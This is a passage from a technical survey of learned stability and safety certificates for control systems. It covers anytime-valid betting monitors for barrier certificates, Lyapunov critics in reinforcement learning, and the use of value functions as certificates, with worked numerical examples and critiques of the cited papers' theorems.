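### A monitor for the barrier condition

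Another option is to keep checking the certificate while the system runs. Yu and colleagues did this for deterministic systems, where one violation proves the certificate invalid. In a random system, $h$ will sometimes fall even if the certificate is valid, so a monitor has to distinguish these chance decreases from a real violation of the certificate's condition.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, let the monitor bet against the certificate. It starts with evidence $M_0=1$ and updates it after every step:

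$$M_{t+1}=M_t\Bigl[1+\lambda_t\bigl(h(x_t)-h(x_{t+1})\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad 0\le\lambda_t\le\frac1{1-h(x_t)} .$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set before it observes the next state. With $\lambda_t=5$, a fall of 0.02 in $h$ multiplies the evidence by 1.1, and an equal rise multiplies it by 0.9. The upper limit on $\lambda_t$ keeps the evidence from becoming negative.

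If the certificate is valid, $h$ does not fall on average, so no betting rule can make the evidence grow on average. Ville's inequality then gives

$$\Pr\bigl(M_t\ge1/\alpha\ \text{at any time}\bigr)\le\alpha .$$

For $\alpha=5$ per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches 20. An ordinary 5 per cent test is valid for one look at a fixed time, and repeating it after every step would make a false alarm much more likely. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that $M$ ever reaches 20 during a run, so the operator can check after every step and stop at any time. This 5 per cent bound applies to each run separately, so over 100 runs the operator would have to set $\alpha=0.05$ per cent per run to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent.

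The adaptive rule of Cao and colleagues bets more when $h$ has recently been falling steadily, and nothing when it has been rising. They compared it with a direct rule that always bets the maximum, which makes the evidence equal to $(1-h(x_t))/(1-h(x_0))$. For each system they simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. These are the results with the constant threshold of 20:

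| System | Rule | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5% | Highest alarm rate from any starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional, valid certificate | Direct | 0% | 4.8% |
| | Adaptive | 0% | 0.9% |
| Oscillator, valid certificate | Both | 0% | 0% |
| Same oscillator, disturbed from step 100 | Direct | 18.1% | 100% |
| | Adaptive | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Two-dimensional, invalid learned certificate | Direct | 24.0% | 69.4% |
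| | Adaptive | 79.0% | 96.3% |

The direct rule works well from the few starting states where $h$ is close to 1, because a small fall in $h$ then increases the evidence many times over. The adaptive rule detects the problem from many more states.

With the default setting, which uses a stricter threshold early in the run, only 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm on each of the two systems with invalid certificates. The evidence also takes time to build up, about 300 steps on the last system.

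The limit on the bets makes a steady slide towards danger hard to detect. If $h$ falls at every step from $h(x_0)$ to zero, the evidence can reach at most $1/(1-h(x_0))$ along the way. For $h(x_0)=0.9$ this bound is 10, but the alarm needs 20. The adaptive rule can exceed the bound only if $h$ sometimes rises, because it can then avoid betting during the rises and gain evidence from the falls.

### What an alarm shows

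An alarm is evidence that the average-change condition fails somewhere along the current run, but it does not predict an accident. The disturbed oscillator triggered alarms in 47 per cent of runs and never left its safe set. An alarm at the 5 per cent level also does not mean that the certificate has a 95 per cent chance of being invalid. If the certificate were invalid in one run out of 100, the monitor detected 47 per cent of those runs, and false alarms occurred at the full 5 per cent rate, the certificate would be invalid in only about 9 per cent of the runs that triggered an alarm.

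The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety. On the system with the invalid learned certificate, 42.9 per cent of runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7 per cent, so more than half of the exits came before an alarm or without one.

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm under a pretrained policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They injected six kinds of fault, such as rotated commands or a constant push, over 180 runs. They used $\alpha=10$ per cent and a lower threshold early in the run, which speeds up detection but weakens the false-alarm guarantee to about 27 per cent, but no fault-free run raised an alarm. Stopping the arm at the alarm cut the number of runs that left the workspace from 83 to 19, compared with 40 under a constant threshold. In many of the missed cases, the arm left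 within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

### When deployment differs from the test

All the bounds on $\varepsilon$ assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the data. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) states that its certificates cover new trajectories "drawn from the same deployment law". Critics can fairly object that accidents tend to happen when conditions change, which is when the bounds no longer apply. Worn motors, new surroundings, different starting states and retraining the controller all change the distribution.

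If the change has a known limit, a weaker bound still holds. When no set of trajectories is more than $r$ times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure probability in use is at most $r\varepsilon$. With $r = 10$, a bound of 0.7 per cent becomes 7 per cent. Using this bound requires a value for $r$, which test data alone cannot provide. If the dynamics themselves change, the system may follow trajectories that had no chance of occurring in the test, and then no finite $r$ exists.

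Another option is to train for changes in advance. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) builds on the framework of Boffi and colleagues to learn certificates that should also hold under adversarial perturbations. This approach makes assumptions about the kind and size of perturbation instead of the exact distribution.

Conformal prediction, which is popular in control, makes the same assumption as the plain test. It gives each test trajectory a score, such as its worst violation, and bounds the chance that a new trajectory will score higher than the one at a chosen rank. Adaptive versions move the threshold as errors occur, which keeps the error rate at its target even when the distribution shifts. Cao and colleagues object that such guarantees hold only on average or in the long run and do not limit false alarms at every moment of a single run.

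The betting monitor handles this problem better because its false-alarm guarantee does not require the deployed system to resemble the training data. The guarantee requires only that the barrier condition holds on the current system, which is the claim the monitor tests. The disturbed oscillator is an example of such a shift, since its certificate was valid until step 100. The monitor does not bound the risk after the change or guarantee that it will detect the change in time.

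After an alarm, the operator can stop the system and use the recorded runs for retraining. Cao and colleagues did this with the robot arm, and after retraining only one of the 180 faulty runs left the workspace. These runs had the same starting states and faults as before, so they were not a fresh test. Even in a fresh test, one failure in 180 runs would only bound the risk at 5 per cent with $\delta=0.001$, and only for those six faults.

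## Lyapunov functions learned as critics in reinforcement learning

A test on fresh trajectories needs a finished controller, but in reinforcement learning a certificate could also help steer the policy through the thousands of changes made during training. Actor-critic algorithms train a critic alongside the policy (the actor), so several groups have tried to make that critic behave like a Lyapunov function. Its values push the policy towards stabilising actions during training. The critic may also serve afterwards as evidence that the controller is stable, but the experiments support this use much less well than its use in training.

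### A critic built from a stability cost

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee*, replaced the reward with a cost $c(x,u)$ that measures only instability. This cost is the expected distance of the next state from the goal, or from a reference signal if the system has to follow one. Their critic $V(x,u)$ has the squared form that Richards and colleagues used, with the action as an extra input. Squaring keeps the critic from being negative but does not guarantee that it is zero at the goal. They train it to predict the sum of future costs, either over the next $N$ steps or over an unlimited future with discounting, as an ordinary value function does.

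The policy then has to satisfy

$$\mathbb E\bigl[V(x',\pi(x'))-V(x,u)+\rho\,c(x,u)\bigr]\le0,$$

where the average runs over recorded transitions and $\rho$ sets how fast $V$ should fall. If $V$ goes from 5 to 4.95 on a transition with cost 1 and $\rho=0.1$, the expression is 0.05, so $V$ falls too slowly. A Lagrange multiplier weights the expression in the policy's loss. It grows while the average is positive and shrinks towards zero while the condition holds. The only other term in the loss keeps the policy random enough to explore.

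The gradient reaches the policy because $V$ takes the action as an input, so we can differentiate $V(x',u')$ with respect to $u'$, and then $u'$ with respect to the policy's parameters. The critic thus removes the need for $\partial f/\partial u$, which recorded transitions don't provide, but any error in the critic's slope with respect to the action directly affects the policy update.

Han and colleagues compared their method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, over ten random seeds. The two reached similar final costs on four of the six main tasks. On the other two, SAC sometimes found no working policy for a simulated gene network and converged to worse solutions on the four-legged Minitaur robot. When the experimenters pushed a cart balancing a pole, the pole fell less often under the new policies than under SAC or LQR. The paper reports these results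 as curves from 100 trials per setting, without a table of rates. The pole also fell more often as the critic's horizon grew, and most often when the horizon was unlimited.

In *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019), Han, Zhang and colleagues had already trained a policy against a second network that generated worst-case disturbances. The policy recovered from pushes four to six times as strong as the largest control force, while the other methods almost always failed under such pushes. The paper's theorem also uses an average decrease in the Lyapunov function.

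### What an average decrease proves

The 2020 theorem gives conditions for stability in mean cost, which means that the expected cost tends to zero from every starting state whose cost is below some limit. It assumes that the closed loop settles into a unique long-run distribution of states, that training can start from any state in the region, and that $V$ lies between two fixed multiples of the cost. Under these assumptions, the system is stable in mean cost if $V$ falls, on average over the states visited in the long run, by at least $\rho$ times the average cost.

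A Lyapunov function has to fall at every state, which is a much stronger requirement. Suppose $V$ takes the values 4, 6, 9 and 1 along a run. It rises at two of the three steps, yet its average change is −1. The intermediate values cancel in the sum,

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\bigl(V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\bigr)=\frac{V(x_N)-V(x_0)}N,$$

so only the first and last values matter. A robot that falls over and gets up again could pass. An average decrease therefore does not make any set $\{V\le c\}$ forward invariant.

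In the long run the condition constrains $V$ even less. As $N$ grows, the right-hand side goes to zero for any bounded $V$, and the theorem's inequality becomes $0\le-\rho$ times the long-run average cost. Since a cost is never negative, this holds only if the average cost is already zero, which is essentially what the theorem is meant to prove. The proof also assumes that the probability density of the state stays below a fixed bound at all times, which is impossible for a system that settles at a single point, because all the probability ends up there. The theorem therefore adds little to measuring the long-run cost, and the good results are better explained by the training signal than by the guarantee.

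### A critic trained without the reward

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, separate stability from the reward. Their Lyapunov critic is an ordinary network with random initial weights, and it learns from the certificate loss alone. Their algorithm, POLYC, works as follows:

1. It initialises the policy, the Lyapunov critic $V$, and a second critic $J$ that predicts rewards.
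2. It runs the current policy and stores every state, action, reward and next state.
3. It draws a batch of transitions and computes the loss from *Neural Lyapunov Control*, with the finite difference $(V(x')-V(x))/\Delta t$ in place of the Lie derivative.
4. It changes the weights of $V$ by one gradient step that reduces this loss.
5. It draws another batch and uses the rewards and $J$ to compute the usual advantage $A$ of each action.
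6. It mixes the advantage with a penalty for any rise in $V$:
$$A_\beta=(1-\beta)\,A+\beta\min\Bigl(0,-\frac{V(x')-V(x)}{\Delta t}\Bigr).$$
7. It updates the policy with $A_\beta$, moves $J$ towards the observed returns, and goes back to step 2 after a set number of policy updates.

The weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero whenever $V$ falls, no matter how quickly. The method updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective.

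### One update in numbers

The earlier system has velocity $1.5s+u$ and a time step of 0.1. At $s=0.8$, the policy draws inputs with mean −0.6 and standard deviation 0.2. If it draws −0.5, the next state is 0.87. A critic $V=\theta s^2$ with a single weight, $\theta=1$, then rises from 0.64 to 0.7569, a rate of 1.169, so the loss on this transition is 1.169.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is also 1.169. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers $\theta$ to 0.883, and the rate becomes 1.032.

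Now suppose the action earned a reward of 1, while $J$ predicts 10 at both states and $\gamma=0.99$. A one-step advantage is $1+0.99\times10-10=0.9$, so by the reward alone the action was a good one. With $\beta=0.5$,

$$A_\beta=0.5\times0.9-0.5\times1.032=-0.066 .$$

The sign has flipped, so the update makes the action less likely. For a policy with this mean and spread, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(-0.5+0.6)/0.2^2=2.5$. A step of size 0.1 moves the mean from −0.6 to about −0.617, which pushes the state back slightly harder. The state moves towards zero only once the input falls below −1.2, so the policy needs many more such updates.

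With $\beta=0.4$, the mixed advantage would have been 0.127, and the same action would have become more likely. The mixed advantage is zero at $\beta=0.47$. Chang and Gao also describe an optional rule that adjusts $\beta$ during training, but as printed it lowers $\beta$ when $V$ rises, which looks like a sign error. They saw little difference from using it and left it out.

The example also shows a weakness of the loss, which the critic can reduce simply by shrinking $V$. The critic's step reduced the loss by 12 per cent without changing the shape of $V$ or the motion of the system. A real network can also change the shape of $V$, but it can always shrink $V$ too, because the loss has no margin to exclude $V=0$. If $V$ reached zero, the penalty would vanish and the algorithm would reduce to PPO with a smaller advantage.

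### The Almost Lyapunov conditions

A critic trained in this way usually breaks the decrease condition somewhere. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, proved that small violations need not matter. Their theorem concerns the region $D$ where $V$ lies between two positive levels $c_1$ and $c_2$. For a chosen rate $a>0$, let $\Omega$ be the part of $D$ where $V$ fails to fall faster than $aV$. The dynamics and the gradient of $V$ must have Lipschitz constants on $D$, which must be bounded, and the following conditions must hold:

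- Everywhere in $D$ outside $\Omega$, $\dot V<-aV$.
- The largest value of $\dot V$ in $D$ is less than $a\,c_1$.
- The system does not stand still anywhere in $D$, so $f(x)\ne0$ there.
- Each connected piece of $\Omega$ has a volume of at most $\varepsilon$, which is below a threshold $\bar\varepsilon$.

Then $V$ stays below $c_2$ along every trajectory that starts with $V<c_2-r$, and eventually it stays below $c_1+r$. Here $r=h\varepsilon^{1/n}+g\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions, with constants $g$ and $h$ constructed in the proof.

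Chang and Gao write $B$ for the region $D$, and their restatement requires the decrease on $\Omega\setminus B$. This set is empty because $\Omega$ lies inside $B$, so the requirement has no effect. The set should be $B\setminus\Omega$, as in the original. The restatement also omits the condition that $f$ is nonzero. Without that condition, a trajectory could get stuck in an arbitrarily small patch, as in the earlier example of a narrow bump in the velocity.

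The proof bounds how long a trajectory can spend in a bad patch. If $V$ rises at a state, the Lipschitz constants imply that a small ball around that state also belongs to $\Omega$. As the state moves, a disc around it sweeps out a tube inside the patch. The patch has limited volume and the system has a minimum speed, so the trajectory soon has to leave. $V$ therefore decreases overall as the trajectory crosses a patch.

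How small the patches must be depends on the constants. In one two-dimensional example, the slope of $V$ is at most 1, both Lipschitz constants are 1, speeds lie between 0.1 and 1, $a=1$, and $c_1=0.1$. If $V$ rises at a rate of up to 0.05, the proof allows patches with an area of about 0.0004. But the same constants imply that any patch in which $V$ rises has an area of at least 0.0079, unless it touches the edge of $D$, so the theorem cannot apply. If $V$ never rises faster than 0.0005, the allowed area is 0.011 and the theorem can apply. In this example, the theorem therefore allows $V$ to rise slightly inside the patches, but requires it to fall at a rate of at least 0.1 outside them.

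### Checking the conditions cell by cell

To find $\Omega$, Chang and Gao divide the state space into cells and measure the finite difference of $V$ from the centre of each. They choose the cell size from the Lipschitz constant of the Lie derivative, so that the value at the centre constrains the values in the rest of the cell. Then they look for a level set of $V$ that contains only a few small groups of failing cells. The check needs a simulator that can start from any state and, like the proofs based on Lipschitz bounds, a Lipschitz constant.

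A grid with ten cells per axis has 100 cells for the pendulum, 10,000 for a car with four state variables, and $10^{12}$ for a quadrotor with twelve. At a million steps per second, simulating one step from each of the quadrotor's cells would take more than 11 days. This grid is also coarse. If each variable runs from −1 to 1, the corners of a twelve-dimensional cell lie 0.35 from its centre, and a Lie derivative with a Lipschitz constant of 10 could change by as much as 3.5 over that distance.

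Chang and Gao report a checked region for three of their five test systems.

| System | Region reported | Comparison with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Yes | Sample trajectories: both Lyapunov methods bring the pole upright directly, while PPO and SAC let it swing down first |
| Quadrotor | Yes | The method of Han and colleagues learned no working controller |
| Car following a path | Yes | All methods worked on the training path, and POLYC did best on an unseen one |
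| Hopper (one-legged robot) | No | Learning curves over five seeds: usually faster than PPO, about equal to SAC |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | No | As for Hopper |

The paper gives no cell sizes or values for $\bar\varepsilon$, so readers cannot tell whether the failing cells were small enough for the theorem. For the quadrotor, the evidence is a plot of the critic and its Lie derivative, which can show only a slice of the twelve-dimensional state space.

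In the pendulum plots, POLYC's critic had a level set with only a few failing cells near the centre. A critic fitted to the PPO policy failed in so many places that Chang and Gao found no usable region. Han and colleagues' critic satisfied the decrease condition over a wider area but failed more often near the goal. The quadratic function from LQR did not work for the POLYC controller, which suggests that a neural controller may need a neural certificate.

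The paper compares behaviour mostly through figures. It reports no success rates over random starts, and its evidence for an advantage on the car task is a figure showing one new path. The PPO and SAC policies also ended with the pendulum upright, so its detour through the bottom does not necessarily show instability.

### Certifying a policy that keeps changing

A Lyapunov function is specific to one closed loop, and every policy update changes that loop. In the one-variable system, the policy $u=-2s$ gives a velocity of $-0.5s$, and $V=s^2$ is a valid certificate. If an update changes the policy to $u=-1.4s$, the velocity becomes $+0.1s$ and $V$ increases everywhere except at the goal.

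Data collected under an old policy do not show the effect of changing the policy. At $s=0.8$ the old policy chose −1.6, and the stored transition leads to 0.76. On that transition $V$ falls at a rate of 0.624, so the certificate loss is zero. The new policy would choose −1.12 and move the state to 0.808, with $V$ rising at a rate of 0.129. A critic trained on the stored transition is not penalized for this increase, because the loss still evaluates the old policy.

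Chang and Gao therefore need data from the current policy, which they acknowledge makes their method sample-inefficient. They suggest importance sampling, which weights each old transition by how likely the new policy is to take the recorded action. But if both policies have a standard deviation of 0.2, the old action of −1.6 is only 5.6 per cent as likely under the new policy as under the old one, so old data are almost useless after a large update. Han and colleagues reuse old transitions freely and describe the resulting estimate of the decrease as unbiased, which is true only if the current policy produced the data.

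A practical solution is to freeze the policy after training, then fit and test the certificate on new trajectories. The statistical bounds for finished controllers then apply, but the policies that run during training remain uncertified.

Reward and stability can also conflict. Han and colleagues avoid this by making the cost the whole objective, but their method then cannot train Hopper or Walker to run as fast as possible, since running forward is not convergence to a point. For these tasks, Chang and Gao apply the Lyapunov critic only to the joint angles that keep the robot upright, and leave speed to the reward. As with the goal-seeking term in SABLAS, the result depends on the relative weights of the two aims, and $V$ may still rise where they conflict.

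### Adaptive decrease rates

The required rate of decrease is hard to choose in advance. A slow rate gives the policy little guidance, and early in training a fast one may be out of reach. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) introduces an algorithm called ALAC that tightens the requirement as the policy improves. Its critic estimates the discounted sum of future costs, and the policy has to satisfy

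$$\mathbb E[V(x')]\le\frac{1-k}{1-k\lambda}\,\mathbb E[V(x)] .$$

The algorithm sets $k=1-m$ and $\lambda=m$, where $m$ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, clipped to between 0 and 1. It also caps $\lambda$ at the discount factor. When the policy meets the constraint, $m$ falls and the constraint gets stricter. $V$ has to fall by an average of 1.1 per cent per step at $m=0.9$, 33 per cent at $m=0.5$ and 89 per cent at $m=0.1$. If the policy can't meet the stricter constraint, $m$ rises again.

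This is still an average over visited states, so it proves no more than Han and colleagues' condition. The paper also bounds the error from finite-length runs, but the bound is loose. If costs are at most 1, $\gamma=0.99$, $k=1$ and an unknown exponent in the formula is one half, the bound is 12.6 after 1,000 steps, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 16 million steps.

The experiments are more useful because they give average costs on ten simulated robotic tasks. ALAC had the lowest cost on seven of them. It had a lower cost than POLYC on all ten, and POLYC did worse than the original method of Han and colleagues on eight. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the costs were 1.7 for ALAC, 119.5 for the original method of Han and colleagues, and 168.8 for POLYC. The goal in these tasks is to minimise a stability cost, so POLYC cannot benefit from its separate reward. A second version of the method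 of Han and colleagues had a cost of 1.8 on HalfCheetah, so the two versions differed far more from each other than the better one did from ALAC.

### A critic with a fallback controller

*A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee* (Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues, 2020) imposes the decrease condition while the system runs. At each time step, the method chooses the action and the critic's weights together so that the critic's predicted value falls. One constraint limits how much a change of weights may raise the critic's value at the current state, since relearning could otherwise undo the decrease. The method guarantees that the state reaches a small ball around the goal and stays there, provided that some choice of action and weights satisfies the constraints at every step. But it requires the system's equations and a known control Lyapunov function.

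*Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) replaced both with a controller that already stabilises the system. At each step, CALF tries to refit its critic under two constraints. The critic's value at the current state must be at least $\nu$ below the last accepted value, and it must lie between two multiples of the squared distance to the goal. If the fit succeeds, CALF uses the critic to choose the next action. Otherwise, the stabilising controller acts and the critic keeps its last accepted weights.

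The proof is a counting argument. Each accepted fit lowers the critic's value by at least $\nu$, and the value can't go below zero. If it starts at 5 and $\nu=0.01$, at most 499 fits can succeed. After the last one, only the given fallback controller acts, and it stabilises the system by assumption. The convergence guarantee therefore comes from the fallback controller, not from what the critic has learned.

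The accepted decrease also doesn't guarantee that the robot gets closer to the goal, because the critic's weights may change at every step. Suppose the critic must stay between 0.1 and 10 times the squared distance to the goal, and its last accepted value was 5 at distance 1. If the robot then moves away to distance 1.2, the critic may take any value from 0.144 to 14.4, so a new fit with the value 4.99 is accepted. The lower bound rules out this value only beyond a distance of about 7. At ten steps per second, the value could fall by 0.01 per step for 499 steps, or about 50 seconds, which is longer than the 30-second runs in the experiment.

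In that experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach the origin from one starting pose, and a patch of ground on the way slowed it down. CALF reached the target with all 25 random seeds. It learned to go around the patch, which the given controller ignored, and achieved a lower cost. A similar learner without the fallback or the enforced constraints reached the target only in some runs, and the plain version never did. Here the fallback helped learning as well as safety, though the evidence comes from one task with three state variables.

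The latest work in this line gives up both the fallback controller and the model-free setting. Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, makes the moving weights an explicit part of the method. If the critic's weights $\theta$ change over time, its total rate of change is

$$\dot V=\nabla_xV\cdot f+\nabla_\theta V\cdot\dot\theta .$$

The rate of change of the Lyapunov function $V$ has two terms, one from the motion of the state and one from the change in the weights. When the first term is too large, the controller adjusts the weights so that the second compensates. Computing the first term requires the system's equations. The weights must also stay within fixed limits, and sometimes no permitted change is enough. Osinenko gives the example $\dot x=x+u$ with $V=\theta x^2$, $u=-2\theta x$ and $\theta$ between 0.1 and 1. At $\theta=0.75$ the controller is stable.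 With $\theta$ held at 0.1, $V$ rises at a rate of $0.16x^2$, and only decreasing $\theta$ could offset this, but $\theta$ is already at its lower limit.

The test system was a cart that had to swing a pole up and balance it with a force of at most 12 newtons. Osinenko fixed the controller, then drew 600 random starting states, and the controller succeeded from all of them. Of these states, 400 came from a uniform distribution over a wide range. By the plain test, those 400 successes bound the failure probability for starts drawn this way at 1.7 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. The pictures for POLYC do not allow a bound of this kind.

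Model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with the equations, did better on 100 matched starts with the pole hanging down. Its median cost was 420 against 1,209, and it settled in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.4, but it used about 1.7 times as much computing time. The formal proof for the critic covers only a radius of about $3\times10^{-8}$ around the upright position. A variant that updated its action every 4 milliseconds instead of every 2 passed all 20 development runs. The pole also settled in all of the next 300 runs, but in one the critic violated its decrease condition twice.

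## Using a value function as a certificate

POLYC and related methods train a special critic on certificate conditions. But reinforcement learning already produces a critic, an ordinary value function that predicts future reward or cost. If this function met the conditions of a certificate, an engineer would get a proof with little extra work. Whether it meets them depends on the discount factor and on how the designer defines the reward.

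### Discounting and the decrease condition

Take a deterministic system under a fixed policy, with a cost $c$ that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. Its value function satisfies $J(x)=c(x)+\gamma J(x')$, and like a Lyapunov function it is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. Solving for $J(x')$ and subtracting $J(x)$ gives

$$J(x')-J(x)=\frac{(1-\gamma)J(x)-c(x)}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, $\gamma=1$ and the right-hand side is $-c(x)$, so $J$ falls at every step. With discounting, $J$ falls only where $c$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)J$. For example, at $\gamma=0.99$, a state with $J=60$ and $c=0.5$ leads to an increase in $J$ of $(0.6-0.5)/0.99\approx 0.1$.

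The quantity $(1-\gamma)J$ is a weighted average of the present and future costs, so $J$ rises wherever the present cost is below that average. This happens when the cost has to rise before it can fall. For example, a pole that is near upright but moving too fast to catch has to fall and swing around again.

This can happen even in a system that reaches its goal in two steps. Suppose two state variables follow $a'=2b$ and $b'=0$, with cost $a^2+0.01b^2$ and $\gamma=0.9$. From $a=0$, $b=1$, the costs are 0.01, 4 and 0, and the values of $J$ are 3.61, 4 and 0. The exact value function rises on the first step, so it isn't a Lyapunov function, even though the system is stable.

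The value function $J$ always falls if $J(x)\le K\,c(x)$ at every state, for some constant $K$ below $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this allows the value to be almost 100 times the present cost $c(x)$.

A learned critic $\hat J$ can fail even where the exact function succeeds. It satisfies its consistency equation only up to some error $e(x)=\hat J(x)-c(x)-\gamma\hat J(x')$, and its change over one step is

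$$\hat J(x')-\hat J(x)=\frac{(1-\gamma)\hat J(x)-c(x)-e(x)}{\gamma}.$$

Training makes $e^2$ small on average, but the decrease condition has to hold at every state. Suppose the exact value $J$ is 10 at one state and the cost is 0.5, so that $J$ falls to 9.60 at the next state. A critic that is 3 per cent too low at the first state and 3 per cent too high at the second predicts 9.70 and then 9.88. Errors of this size are usually considered small, but they make the critic rise where it should fall. Near the goal, where the exact decrease shrinks to zero, even smaller errors can violate the condition.

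### When the optimal controller is unstable

With a small discount factor, the optimal controller can also fail to stabilise the system. Consider $s'=2s+u$ with cost $s^2+u^2$. The optimal controller stabilises this system only if $\gamma$ is above 1/3. At $\gamma=0.3$ the state grows by 8 per cent per step under the optimal controller, because stopping the growth takes control effort now and later costs are heavily discounted. No certificate of stability exists for this controller, even though its value function is finite.

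A 2017 theorem by Romain Postoyan and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for stability. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, restate it for linear systems with quadratic costs. The idea is to add a second function $W$, called a residual, that satisfies

$$W(x')-W(x)\le c(x)-a\,J_1(x)$$

for some $a>0$, where $J_1$ is the undiscounted optimal value. Such a $W$ has to fall when the cost is low but the state is still far from the goal, which is where $J$ may rise. Since $J\le J_1$, the discounted value function satisfies

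$$J(x')-J(x)\le -c(x)+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}J_1(x).$$

When we add the two inequalities, the costs cancel, and $J+W$ falls at every step if $\gamma>1/(1+a)$.

For the scalar system, this method certifies stability only for $\gamma>0.809$, far above the true threshold of 1/3. The value function $J$ does not cause this gap, because in one dimension it is a multiple of $s^2$ and therefore a Lyapunov function whenever the closed loop is stable.

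In *Discounted LQR*, De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) also find the earlier conditions conservative. They derive new ones for linear systems, including some that are both necessary and sufficient. When discounting makes the optimal controller unstable, they construct a stabilising controller that is nearly optimal. For random dynamics, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker property called practical recurrence in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. Roughly, the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the goal, and a discount factor closer to 1 allows a smaller neighbourhood.

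### Decrease over several steps

Long and colleagues keep the residual but relax the decrease condition. Let $x_1,\dots,x_M$ be the next $M$ states after $x$. They require

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i)<V(x),\qquad \sigma_i(x)\ge0,\qquad \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i(x)\ge1 .$$

In the two-step example, $M=2$ with weights 0.4 and 1.6 is enough. The weighted average of the next two values is $(0.4\times4+1.6\times0)/2=0.8$, below 3.61, so $J$ passes without a residual.

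The condition is still enough to prove stability. If $V$ were at least $V(x)$ at all $M$ of the next states, their weighted average would be at least $V(x)$ too. So $V$ must drop below its starting value within $M$ steps, and the same argument then applies from the state where it drops. In training, Long and colleagues require the average to be at least 2 per cent below $V(x)$, which makes $V$ shrink geometrically along the sequence of states found this way. The system passes through fewer than $M$ other states between one of these and the next, and a Lipschitz constant limits how far it can stray in that time. This condition applies separately at every starting state, whereas Han and colleagues took an average over all recorded transitions.

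The relaxation has a price, since the set $\{V\le c\}$ is no longer forward invariant. With weights 0.4 and 1.6, $V$ can rise almost fivefold on the first step. For fixed weights that average 1, there is a way to recover an ordinary Lyapunov function. With $M=2$ it is

$$V(x)+\frac{\sigma_2}{2}V(x_1),$$

and its change over one step is exactly the weighted average minus $V(x)$, which is negative. The paper's appendix gives a different formula, $V(x)+\beta V(x_1)$ with $\beta$ below 0.2 for these weights, and that one can fail. The values 1, 4, 0.1 and 0 satisfy the two-step condition, but with $\beta=0.1$ the appendix's function goes from 1.4 to 4.01. The formula above gives 4.2, 4.08 and 0.1.

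For the scalar system, allowing two steps lowers the certified threshold on $\gamma$ from 0.809 to 0.623, and larger $M$ brings it closer to 1/3.

### Tests on trained policies

For policies from reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues add a neural residual to the critic and train a second network to choose the weights. The policy is frozen, so recorded runs are enough for training. They tested two swing-up tasks:

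| Task | Policies | $M$ | Test states | States that met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Pole on a cart | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

TD-MPC combines a learned model with planning. The experiments exclude the PPO policy for the cart because it failed to balance the pole from some starting states. They also exclude a ball around the goal, with radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart. The plain test shows with 99.9 per cent confidence that the condition fails at no more than 0.07 per cent of the pendulum's states and 0.0007 per cent of the cart's. This is strong statistical evidence but not a proof, for the reason the thin ring of failing states illustrated. The experiments include no certificate trained without the critic, so it is unclear how much the value function helped.

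In a second set of experiments, they trained the policy and certificate together and proved the result with a verifier that uses the equations. The baseline was the ordinary one-step condition, $M=1$. These are the volumes of the certified regions of attraction:

| System | $M=1$ | $M=2$ | $M=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path following | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor (6 state variables) | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

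The pendulum's region more than doubled, while the other two grew by about 10 per cent. Verification took longer with larger $M$ because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state. Long and colleagues say that they do not know how to find the smallest workable $M$, that they have not tested the method on humanoids or dexterous hands, and that formal verification with learned weights remains computationally challenging.

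### Counting the steps before failure

For safety, a suitable reward makes the discount useful. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give a reward of 1 for every step that ends outside the forbidden set. Entering the set earns 0 and ends the episode. If the best policy can stay out forever, the optimal value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. If it can stay out for only $k$ more steps, the value is

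$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 9.6 for $k=10$, 63.4 for $k=100$ and 99.3 for $k=500$.

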